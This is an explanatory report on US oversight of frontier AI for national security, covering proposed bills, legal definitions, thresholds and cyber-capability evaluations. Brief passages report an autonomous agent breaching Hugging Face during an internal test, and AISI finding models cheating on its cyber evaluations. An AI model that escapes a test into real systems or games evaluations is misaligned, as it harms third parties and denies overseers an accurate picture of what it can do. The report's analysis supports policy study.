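# Government Oversight of AI Systems Essential to National Security

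## Frontier AI, its data centres and the forms government oversight can take

Government oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) covers any power a government has to be informed about an AI system, test it, set conditions on it, or stop its development or use. Most of the current argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A general-purpose model can write, program, analyse images and operate a computer, although its makers did not build it for any one of those jobs. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is probably no longer there.

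A law needs a firmer definition, and two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives propose different ones. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later modifications. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, applies to systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. Both thresholds measure the computing used to develop a model rather than its capabilities, so a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model that falls below either one. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary of Homeland Security update its definition every year. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower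 it, which is an odd choice if training keeps getting more efficient.

### Training, weights and data centres

A model starts as a very large set of random numbers. In training, a computer feeds the model text and other data, has it predict the next fragment, measures the error, and adjusts each number slightly to reduce that error, repeating this over trillions of fragments. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and following instructions. The final numbers, called the model's weights, are the valuable part because anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model, even without the developer's consent.

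Running a model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. The chips combine the user's request, converted to numbers, with the weights, and the model produces its answer one fragment at a time. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. But a popular model serves millions of people, and AI agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a long task, can run for hours on one instruction.

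Both stages need data centres, buildings full of specialised chips with the electricity and cooling to match. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At that speed, one H100 would need 10²⁶ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds, or roughly 3,200 years, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold. A hundred thousand of them would need 10⁶ seconds, just under 12 days. In practice they take longer because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. To limit these delays, they usually have to sit close together on very fast connections. Inference is easier to spread over many sites, though each copy of a large model still needs several chips because its weights don't fit in one chip's memory.

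Private companies own nearly all frontier AI models and the data centres that run them. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta build and own large data centres, and Google and Meta train frontier models in theirs. Elon Musk's xAI also built its own. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their capacity from cloud companies and specialist data-centre operators. The company that holds a model's weights therefore often doesn't own the building where they are stored, and a rule on physical security does little good if it binds only the tenant.

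The difference between training and running a model also determines when a government can act. It can prevent a model from existing only by intervening before or during training. After that, the weights are a file that can leak. If the developer publishes them, making the model "open-weight", the government cannot retrieve the copies by issuing an order to the developer.

Four federal agencies come up repeatedly in the American dispute. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, directs the cyber defence of civilian federal agencies and helps protect critical infrastructure, the systems whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy or public health. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation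 (CAISI), at the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests AI models for national-security risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also in Commerce, runs export controls, which require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons.

Some government AI offices have new names, but the names do not refer to a new kind of technology. Executive Order 14434 told the executive branch to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI is now officially NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and the AI Security Center is now the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*.

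### From disclosure to public ownership

The weakest form of oversight requires developers to publish or report certain facts. The government can punish a developer that stays silent or lies, but it cannot withhold approval. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments by the day it deploys the model. It would also report critical incidents, such as theft of the weights or loss of control over the model. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, which sets out written procedures for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release or to use in-house. An outside auditor would check each year that they follow it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section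 Summary* (2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. However, because the audit measures a developer against its own framework, a developer that follows a lax framework would pass as long as the framework meets whatever minimum the government sets.

Voluntary testing lets officials examine the model itself, but the developer decides whether to grant access and may release the model whatever the testers find. CAISI tests models on this basis. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which improves the test because safeguards can hide what a model could do for someone who bypasses them.

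Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed CAISI's findings, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out. A developer with something to hide can also decline to take part, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in voluntary review.

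A security standard requires a developer to protect its weights, networks and buildings to a level that someone else has set. If the standard is binding, the government can reject weak protection, order repairs or impose fines, but it gains no say over what the model can do or who may use it. Federal work on this is mostly cooperative so far. NIST has CAISI help industry write voluntary standards, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the NSA and others to work with companies on data centre security. The Congressional Research Service says this could involve shared information, joint testing and technical support, all of which a company may decline. The FRONTIER Act would go a little further by requiring large developers to include the protection of unpublished weights in their safety frameworks.

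Under compulsory review, a developer cannot refuse to be examined. A statute may also impose a waiting period, but a bad result does not by itself block a release. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Obernolte and Trahan's bill would instead require continuous review by private firms, which the government would license. The models would not need a licence. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an "independent verification organization", which could see unredacted records at any time. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The threshold for catastrophic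 risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the verifier found that such a risk was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

Under a licensing system, a developer needs government approval before it can proceed, so official inaction is in effect a refusal. Depending on what the licence covers, the government can refuse a release, a training run or the opening of a data centre, or attach conditions to its approval. Exports of advanced chips to China already require licences. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that licensing records released by a House committee chair in November showed approvals for nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips. Federal law has no general licensing requirement for AI models, and Democrats disagree about whether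 it should. National Law Review describes proposals that go as far as a federal charter for AI companies, modelled on banking, which would apply to the company rather than to each product. A ban is in effect a licensing system that grants no licences. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a ban on "superintelligence" and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

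An emergency order lets the government stop something already under way. The two House bills handle this differently:

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA |
| Trigger | A finding of present or impending catastrophic risk | A finding that a serious incident has already occurred |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use of a model | Operation of a system, or access to it |
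| Duration | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable on a fresh finding | No fixed limit |
| Challenge | Expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, then the courts | Request for reconsideration within 48 hours, with the order still in force, then the courts |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

Under Lieu and Moran's bill, a company would also have to maintain the technical means to shut its system down, even if no one has ordered a shutdown. This requirement would apply to companies that offer a covered system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

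Depending on its trigger, a bill may miss incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed in July. An autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in a breach that began during an internal test of an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that Lieu and Moran's bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and covers only systems on offer to third parties, so it might not have applied to this case, which preceded it by two days. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use. It would also authorize emergency orders, but make them the only means by which any federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

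An emergency order is a stronger power than a licence in that it can halt a working business overnight. But licensing may be the heavier burden, because it delays every release, including harmless ones, while most developers might never receive an emergency order.

Under public ownership, the government owns the weights, the data centres or the whole company, and it decides what to train, what to release and to whom, instead of regulating an outside developer. The United States did this with nuclear technology in 1946, when Congress made a civilian commission the owner of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. In 1954 Congress switched to licensing and let private companies own reactors. None of the leading proposals in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) goes as far as public ownership. They are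 safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and, from some lawmakers, a shutdown capability.

### The position in December 2026

Federal review of models is voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed in June. The accord on internal and external safety auditors that he and six technology executives signed in September is also voluntary. Neither House bill has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have their own frontier-safety laws. A Democratic Congress takes office in January, but Trump opposes restraints on the industry and can veto its bills. He wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI's leading companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).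 The two sides disagree mainly about whether frontier models and their data centres matter enough to national security to warrant government oversight and, if they do, whether it is acceptable for oversight to slow American developers while Chinese laboratories are trying to catch up.

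## What makes an AI system essential to national security

Officials, companies and their critics can mean at least three things when they call an AI system essential to national security: that the state depends on it, that someone could use it against the state, or that a rival could gain by obtaining it. One model can fit all three descriptions, which is probably why people don't distinguish between them. But a government needs to know which one it means before it acts, because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict.

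### Dependence, misuse and rival advantage

The state depends on an AI system if losing it or having it secretly corrupted would seriously damage a function the country cannot do without before the system could be replaced. Frequent use alone does not create this dependence. *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants the government to protect AI as infrastructure, cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI applications at least several times a week. Most of their offices could probably manage without them for a few days. The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is a stronger candidate because the Pentagon plans to build it into military command and control.

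An organization depends on an AI system when replacing it would take longer than the organization can operate without it. For example, a hospital network depends on its current model if it can work on paper for three days but needs two weeks to move its software to another model. The remedy is to ensure continuity of service through a second supplier, spare capacity elsewhere, and contracts that stop a developer from withdrawing the system without notice.

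Misuse is a different problem, in which the system lets someone do serious damage that they could not otherwise do, faster than defenders can respond. Hacking is the clearest current example. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with the help of Anthropic's Mythos model. An attacker with the same model could have searched for the same vulnerabilities. The system can also cause damage itself, as when an agent running on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July. These risks call for safeguards such as vetting users, training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for abuse and keeping the means to shut the system off.

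A rival gains from obtaining a system if the system gives it an ability it could not soon build or buy. Such a system calls for secrecy, which means protecting its weights and training methods from theft and controlling exports. The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) lists the disruption of infrastructure and the theft of emerging technology as separate threats, and either can occur without the other. Stealing a system's weights does not immediately damage a power grid, and a criminal with a paid account can use the system to attack the grid without access to its weights.

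The remedies can conflict. A system is easier to keep running if there are more copies of it, at more sites, with more people who know how to run it, but all of these make it harder to keep secret. Shutting a model down is the ultimate safeguard, but it also cuts off any hospital that depends on the model. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the company could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, including Americans.

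Executive Order 14409 pursues all three remedies. Its policy statement, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to hardening computer systems, protecting American intellectual property from theft and cultivating advanced AI capabilities. Under the order, officials should examine the most capable hacking models before release, but rural hospitals and community banks should also be able to use them for their own defence. Calling such a model essential therefore doesn't settle whether more or fewer people should have it.

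### Four legal tests

American law has no single test for any of this. Four texts come close, each written for a narrower job.

The phrase "essential to the national security of the United States" comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 4817 of title 50 of the U.S. Code requires the President to run a continuing process, across several departments, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that fit this description, excluding those already in certain other categories of critical technology. The section does not define "essential". Once officials have identified a technology, Commerce must set export controls on it. With some exceptions, these must at least require a licence for exports to countries under a U.S. embargo, including an arms embargo. Those countries include China.

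Section 4817(a)(2)(B) requires officials to consider how the technology is developing abroad, how export controls may affect its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread to other countries. Subsection (a)(2)(C) adds a period for public notice and comment.

The main objection to AI oversight is that it would slow developers down while China catches up. Developers usually raise this as an argument against regulation, but the export control statute already requires officials to consider it. Officials who skip the statutory process also skip the stage at which they would have to gather evidence about the objection.

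The duty is limited because "take into account" does not specify how much weight each factor gets, so Commerce could conclude that a control would hurt American developers and impose it anyway. The Act's general policy statement, in section 4811 of the same title of the U.S. Code, is somewhat firmer. It calls for continuing evaluation of how controls affect American technological leadership, to avoid harming it, and states that controls by one country are generally less effective on items widely available elsewhere. These provisions concern exports, so if Congress required testing before a model's domestic release, section 4817 would not require anyone to assess how much the testing slowed American laboratories.

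The listed factors also don't help much in deciding what is essential. Foreign development bears on whether a rival would gain, but the other two factors concern the export control rather than the technology. This gap began to matter in practice when Commerce cited section 4817 in the June order. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Obernolte, Lieu and two other members of Congress asked what "principled distinctions" separated Anthropic's models from others with overlapping abilities, and whether the department had gone through notice and comment. The statute allows interim controls, by letter to a single company, on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", so on a plain reading the identification has to come first.

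The U.S. Code's *Critical infrastructures protection* section (42 U.S.C. 5195c) defines critical infrastructure more fully, as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. A system therefore qualifies because the country depends on it. An AI model could qualify, since virtual assets count, but the damage a criminal does with a working model would not qualify it, however severe. The section's policy also concerns continuity, calling for the government to work in partnership with companies to keep disruptions rare, brief and manageable.

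The phrase "so vital" leaves a lot to judgement, and the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* lists defining and identifying such infrastructure among its enduring concerns. In practice the government works through 16 designated sectors, but *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules* (Brown, Brown and White, 2026) describes companies trying to work out whether they belong to one, because the answer is likely to decide whether new incident-reporting rules apply to them. AI is not a sector of its own. A government statement of 2 December, quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026), names AI developers and cloud companies separately from "our critical infrastructure providers".

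ARI explains that CISA has proposed four conditions for designating a new critical infrastructure sector. Its members must provide common functions, their disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage the risk, and designation must bring a benefit. Because the last two conditions concern whether designation would be useful, an official could decline to designate something vital if doing so would add nothing, as with export controls.

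The term "national security system" is narrower, and depends on who uses the system. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2020) section (44 U.S.C. 3552) limits it to information systems used or operated by a federal agency, or by a contractor or other organisation on its behalf. The system must also serve one of a few listed functions, such as supporting intelligence work, commanding military forces, forming part of a weapon or handling classified information. A system critical to a military or intelligence mission also counts, unless it is used for routine business such as payroll or logistics. A model's capability alone does not make it a national security system. A copy running inside a military targeting system is probably part of one, but a copy of the same model used to answer the public's questions is not.

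Executive Order 14409's test for a "covered frontier model" is the newest of the four and the only one written for AI models. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it, and the director of the NSA decides which models meet the threshold. The developer of a covered model may then offer the government up to 30 days' access before releasing it to other partners. The test covers only one kind of misuse, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it.

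### Computing, revenue or measured capability

A definition in words still needs a line that tells a particular developer whether a rule applies. Legislators and officials have proposed three kinds.

| Threshold | When officials can know it | What it misses | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | Before training begins, from the developer's plans | Efficiently trained models, and skills a model gains from better tools afterwards | Large models with no dangerous skill |
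| Developer's revenue or spending | From the company's accounts | Small firms, free releases, and anyone who steals or adapts a model | Harmless models from rich companies |
| Measured capability | Once there is a model to test | Skills nobody tested for, or that testers failed to draw out | Models whose test scores overstate what they can do in practice |

Computing is an attractive criterion because it can be expressed as a number and gives officials time to act before a model exists. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as training methods improve. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of skill by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations to train today would exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. Two years later, an equally skilled model would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ ÷ 9 = 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

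A developer's revenue is a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. A government that used revenue to decide which models to examine could miss dangerous models from developers that earn little. Revenue is better suited to deciding which developers can afford an expensive duty, and the FRONTIER Act partly uses it that way when it reserves annual audits and outside verifiers for the largest developers.

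Measured capability is closest to what worries governments, but someone has to build the test, keep it current and get access to the model. Secrecy is a further problem. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that because the NSA's benchmark is classified, small developers and outside researchers cannot know where the threshold lies or whether officials apply it consistently. She accepts, however, that classification keeps adversaries from learning which exploits the government can detect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch a mistake.

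Export control offers a way around some of this. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that regulators have long published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that bring a product under control, while keeping their assessment methods classified. She proposes the same for AI. A public screen based on computing power or capability would tell developers whether to expect a review, but the tests used in the review would be secret. Mayer Brown suggests something similar for exports, in which the Commerce Department would publish the technical parameters that concern it in a holding category of the control list.

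Computing seems most useful as an easy first filter that triggers a capability test. It would still miss an efficient model that uses too little computing to trigger the test. Officials would therefore need a second way to test models of any size when an incident or a public test gave them reason to look.

### Four hard cases

The first case is an American developer that publishes the weights of a model with strong hacking skills. A rival can download the model, so there is nothing left to keep secret, and section 4811 already states that controls on widely available items tend to work poorly. Dependence is less of a worry than with a closed model, because each hospital can keep its own copy and the developer cannot switch it off, though a hidden flaw would be in every copy. Misuse is the remaining concern, and safeguards against it are weak because anyone with the weights can try to remove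 them through further training. Once the weights are published, the government can only prosecute attackers and help defenders patch their systems.

Open-weight models also affect the case for restricting closed ones. The four members of Congress asked Commerce whether open-weight models still in public use had the same capability as Anthropic's. If they did, restricting Anthropic's would have done little for security.

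A commercial data centre that serves both hospitals and the military is harder to classify, because the national-security-system test applies to information systems rather than buildings. A military command application in one hall may qualify, while the hospital records in the next hall and the Army's payroll do not. All three share the same power supply, cooling, staff and network connections. If strict rules covered only the military application, an attacker could still disrupt it by targeting the shared cooling.

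The infrastructure test suits a data centre building better because it is based on what would happen if the whole site failed. That depends on whether other sites could take over. If they could do so within minutes, the building may not be vital even though everything running in it is. It therefore makes more sense to assess the service first and then the sites it cannot run without. A government that designated every large data centre would protect some that could fail for a day with little effect.

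In the Gulf case, an American company runs its chips, and perhaps its best models, in a data centre there. The definition of critical infrastructure covers assets vital to the United States and doesn't limit them to American soil, so a foreign data centre could qualify. However, the accompanying policy refers to the "critical infrastructures of the United States", which could be read to exclude foreign sites, and American inspectors would in any case need the host government's consent. If the Pentagon rents capacity there for a mission, the application it runs may be a national security system regardless of the data centre's location.

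Export law gives the US government more control, because it covers exports of goods and technology and their later transfer within the foreign country. Where the chips for an overseas data centre need a licence, the Commerce Department can make it conditional on the site's physical security or on who its customers are. These conditions address a rival's access to the chips and model weights, but they don't keep the site running if the host government cuts the power or a war reaches it. Any American service that depends on the site therefore needs a fallback elsewhere.

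The last case is an inexpensive model that someone has adapted for hacking. It falls below any plausible computing threshold, and its maker may have no revenue. Of the three criteria, only a capability test could catch it, provided someone ran the test. The executive order has no exemption for small or inexpensive models, but there may be one in practice. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the review would cover only American developers' top products and exempt lower-cost software.

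Exempting small models was defensible when officials wrote the order. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, told R&D World around that time that a small model could not yet carry out cybersecurity work independently, but that this might change. If it does, the exemption will cover the models that criminals can most easily afford. Even if testing identified such a model, it would not stop the maker, who is unlikely to volunteer the model for review. The results would mainly help defenders know what to expect.

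### Vague labels and labels that go out of date

Critics of a broad definition have some reason to worry that officials could bring almost anything under it. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency wants access to far more models than the order's threshold is supposed to single out, although the programme is voluntary. ARI's definition of the AI sector covers everything from model developers and chip factories to the power plants on data-centre campuses. That may be reasonable for sharing warnings about attacks, but it would be an enormous scope for a licensing law.

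Discretion also makes it easier for officials to disguise punishment of a company. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute warns that letting officials help choose who gets early access to a model could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. The article notes that the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic was contesting in court. Officials would find it harder to misuse a published threshold, because the company could point to competitors that also exceed it.

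One objection to a narrow definition is that it goes out of date within months, as could happen to both the 10²⁶ threshold and the exemption for cheap models. A narrow list can also change for reasons that have little to do with security. The White House's August strategy describes the federal list of critical and emerging technologies as narrower than a list of everything relevant or even important to national security. According to Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR*, the August revision dropped data centres and advanced cloud services during the largest data-centre building boom on record. The outlet's explanation is that private companies are paying for the data centres, so Washington no longer sees them as a research priority.

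That is a sensible reason to change a research budget, but agencies also consult the list when they write export rules and screen foreign investment, where who pays for the buildings matters much less. The trouble comes from using one label for several purposes. The label has no automatic legal effect, so any restrictions have to come from other rules. Stony Brook University's *Critical & Emerging Technologies* guidance says that working on a listed technology does not by itself make the work restricted or export-controlled.

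The law can address both worries by separating the reason for control from the number that triggers it. Congress can set the reason and the remedy in a statute, for instance by requiring certain safeguards for any model whose hacking ability exceeds what defenders can handle. A regulator can then raise or lower the number through a published procedure. Under Section 4811, the export system is already supposed to be both predictable and flexible. Executive Order 14409 is flexible, but developers cannot predict much from it because they cannot see the threshold. In mid-October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration still had not published its framework and that it was unclear which models the framework covered.

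Designations should also expire unless officials can show that the reason for them still holds. A hospital stops depending on a model once it can switch to another, and keeping a model secret serves no purpose once the rival has built an equivalent. Defenders can patch the vulnerabilities that made a hacking model dangerous. Without an end date, a designation would continue to burden American developers after the reason for it was gone.

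## The argument for oversight and the objections to it

The case for government oversight of frontier AI rests on four claims:

1. Frontier models have abilities that matter to a country's security.
2. Much of the harm from those abilities would fall on people outside the company that built the model.
3. Companies will not protect those people well enough unaided.
4. Government has something to contribute that companies lack.

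The argument depends on all four claims. If companies neglected a danger but officials knew no more about it and had no more power to act, oversight would add paperwork without making anyone safer. Each claim also has stronger and weaker versions, and the version the evidence supports determines how much oversight the claim can justify.

### What frontier models can do

The best evidence concerns hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It tests them on narrow tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in one self-contained system, and on "cyber ranges", in which it must get through a simulated company network where each step depends on the one before. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level narrow task before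 April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time.

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to measure how long a job a model can handle alone. It defines a task's length as the time human experts take, or estimate they would take, to do it, and calculates the length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reports that its estimate of how long this length takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The first rate multiplies the length by about 2.8 in a year, and the second by about 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, but it is hard to know by how much, because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

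The cyber ranges leave more room for improvement, and AISI has made them harder during the year. The December run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the other figures come from AISI's reports.

| Simulated network | Defences | Runs in which the model took over the network |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 (32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human) | Weak security, no defenders | Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
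| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Weak security, no defenders | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10; GPT-5.5, 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 (includes industrial equipment) | Weak security, no defenders | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | Strong security, automated protection, no human defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra, 11 of 11; GPT-5.6 Sol, none |

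Zero Energy is the most informative of these because AISI did not plant a way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI and the American security firm SpecterOps built it as the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. The models started without a login and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, far less than a professional team would charge. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

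OpenAI had already reached a similar judgement about GPT-6 Astra. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous abilities, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them, all without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, named Astra as the first model the company had placed at this level. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

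Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, found a large but less even improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The success rate rose from 14 to 63 percent on challenges Irregular had labelled easy, from 15 to 30 percent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the labels were evidently rough. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rating of Astra, which depends on hardened targets. OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently, but OpenAI both wrote the definition used for the rating and decided that Astra met it.

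The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. AISI tests models on written questions about biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent in biology and 48 percent in chemistry. Frontier models now score far above them in biology and are catching up in chemistry. But someone trying to make a pathogen also needs materials, practical skill and the patience to work out why an experiment failed. AISI warns that knowledge alone falls far short of the help a trained researcher gives in a laboratory.

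The important quantity for policy is "uplift", or how much further a person gets with the model than with textbooks and a search engine. To measure it, researchers would have to set two similar groups the same safe laboratory task, give only one group the model, and compare the results. AISI's tests of protocol writing and laboratory troubleshooting come closer to this than written questions do, and it reports considerable progress on them, but they still test the model rather than a person at a bench. In October 2026, AISI also reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, though further training might undo it. This evidence justifies testing models closely for biological risk, but it doesn't show that they have already made an attack more likely.

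Sceptics object that an evaluation is not a real attack, and much of their evidence comes from AISI's own caveats. Zero Energy had no security team to notice an intruder. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and turned off one of Windows' protections, and a configuration error gave the models more access to the internal network than AISI intended. In the April tests, a model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. This probably matters a great deal, because Irregular found that Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, at 52 percent against 51. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some scores may reflect shortcuts rather than skill. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the December result did not prove AI could reliably break into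 any hardened organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift*, he also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

One reply is that real attacks have begun. In November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, a free program that lets AI models carry out intrusions, against organisations worldwide since August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and that attackers stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also reports that a compromise at a cloud backup service gave access to more than 2,250 customer systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* explains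 that this figure counts systems the attackers tried to sign in to, not confirmed breaches. At the end of November, Britain's Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "AI-enabled". IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* cautions that his statement was not a completed forensic finding and that the government has not named the tools.

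Stricter control of the best American models would probably have prevented few of these attacks. The FBI found that the attackers using ARTEX relied mostly on Chinese models, especially inexpensive ones from DeepSeek. The NCSC said that the weaknesses exploited in recent AI-assisted attacks in Britain were not new, and that the tools gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

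A better reply to the sceptics is that some of the tests used real targets. Astra found and exploited flaws in a real browser, an operating system and a widely deployed database. AISI also estimates that open-weight models reach the frontier's cyber abilities four to seven months later, so a test of a closed model today gives some warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. On this evidence, the best models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and take over a well-secured network that nobody is monitoring. It is still unknown whether they could get past a competent security team.

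### Who bears the loss

Economists use the word "externality" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Pollution is the usual example, because a factory's neighbours breathe its smoke without sharing its profits.

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2 percent chance of causing a cyberattack with $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $200 million. Another month of work on safeguards would cut the chance to 0.5 percent and the expected loss to $50 million, but it would cost the developer $60 million in wages and lost sales. The delay is worth it for society as a whole because it avoids $150 million in expected damage.

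Now suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of any damage, through lawsuits, repairs and lost customers. The extra month then saves it 0.1 × $150 million = $15 million, so the delay loses the developer a net $45 million. It will release the model now, even if all its staff work conscientiously within their budget.

More generally, a safeguard that costs *c* and reduces the expected loss by *R* is worthwhile for society if *c* < *R*, but worthwhile for the developer only if *c* < *s* × *R*, where *s* is the share of the loss that the developer bears. In the example, the developer would delay the release only if *s* were above 60 ÷ 150, or 40 percent.

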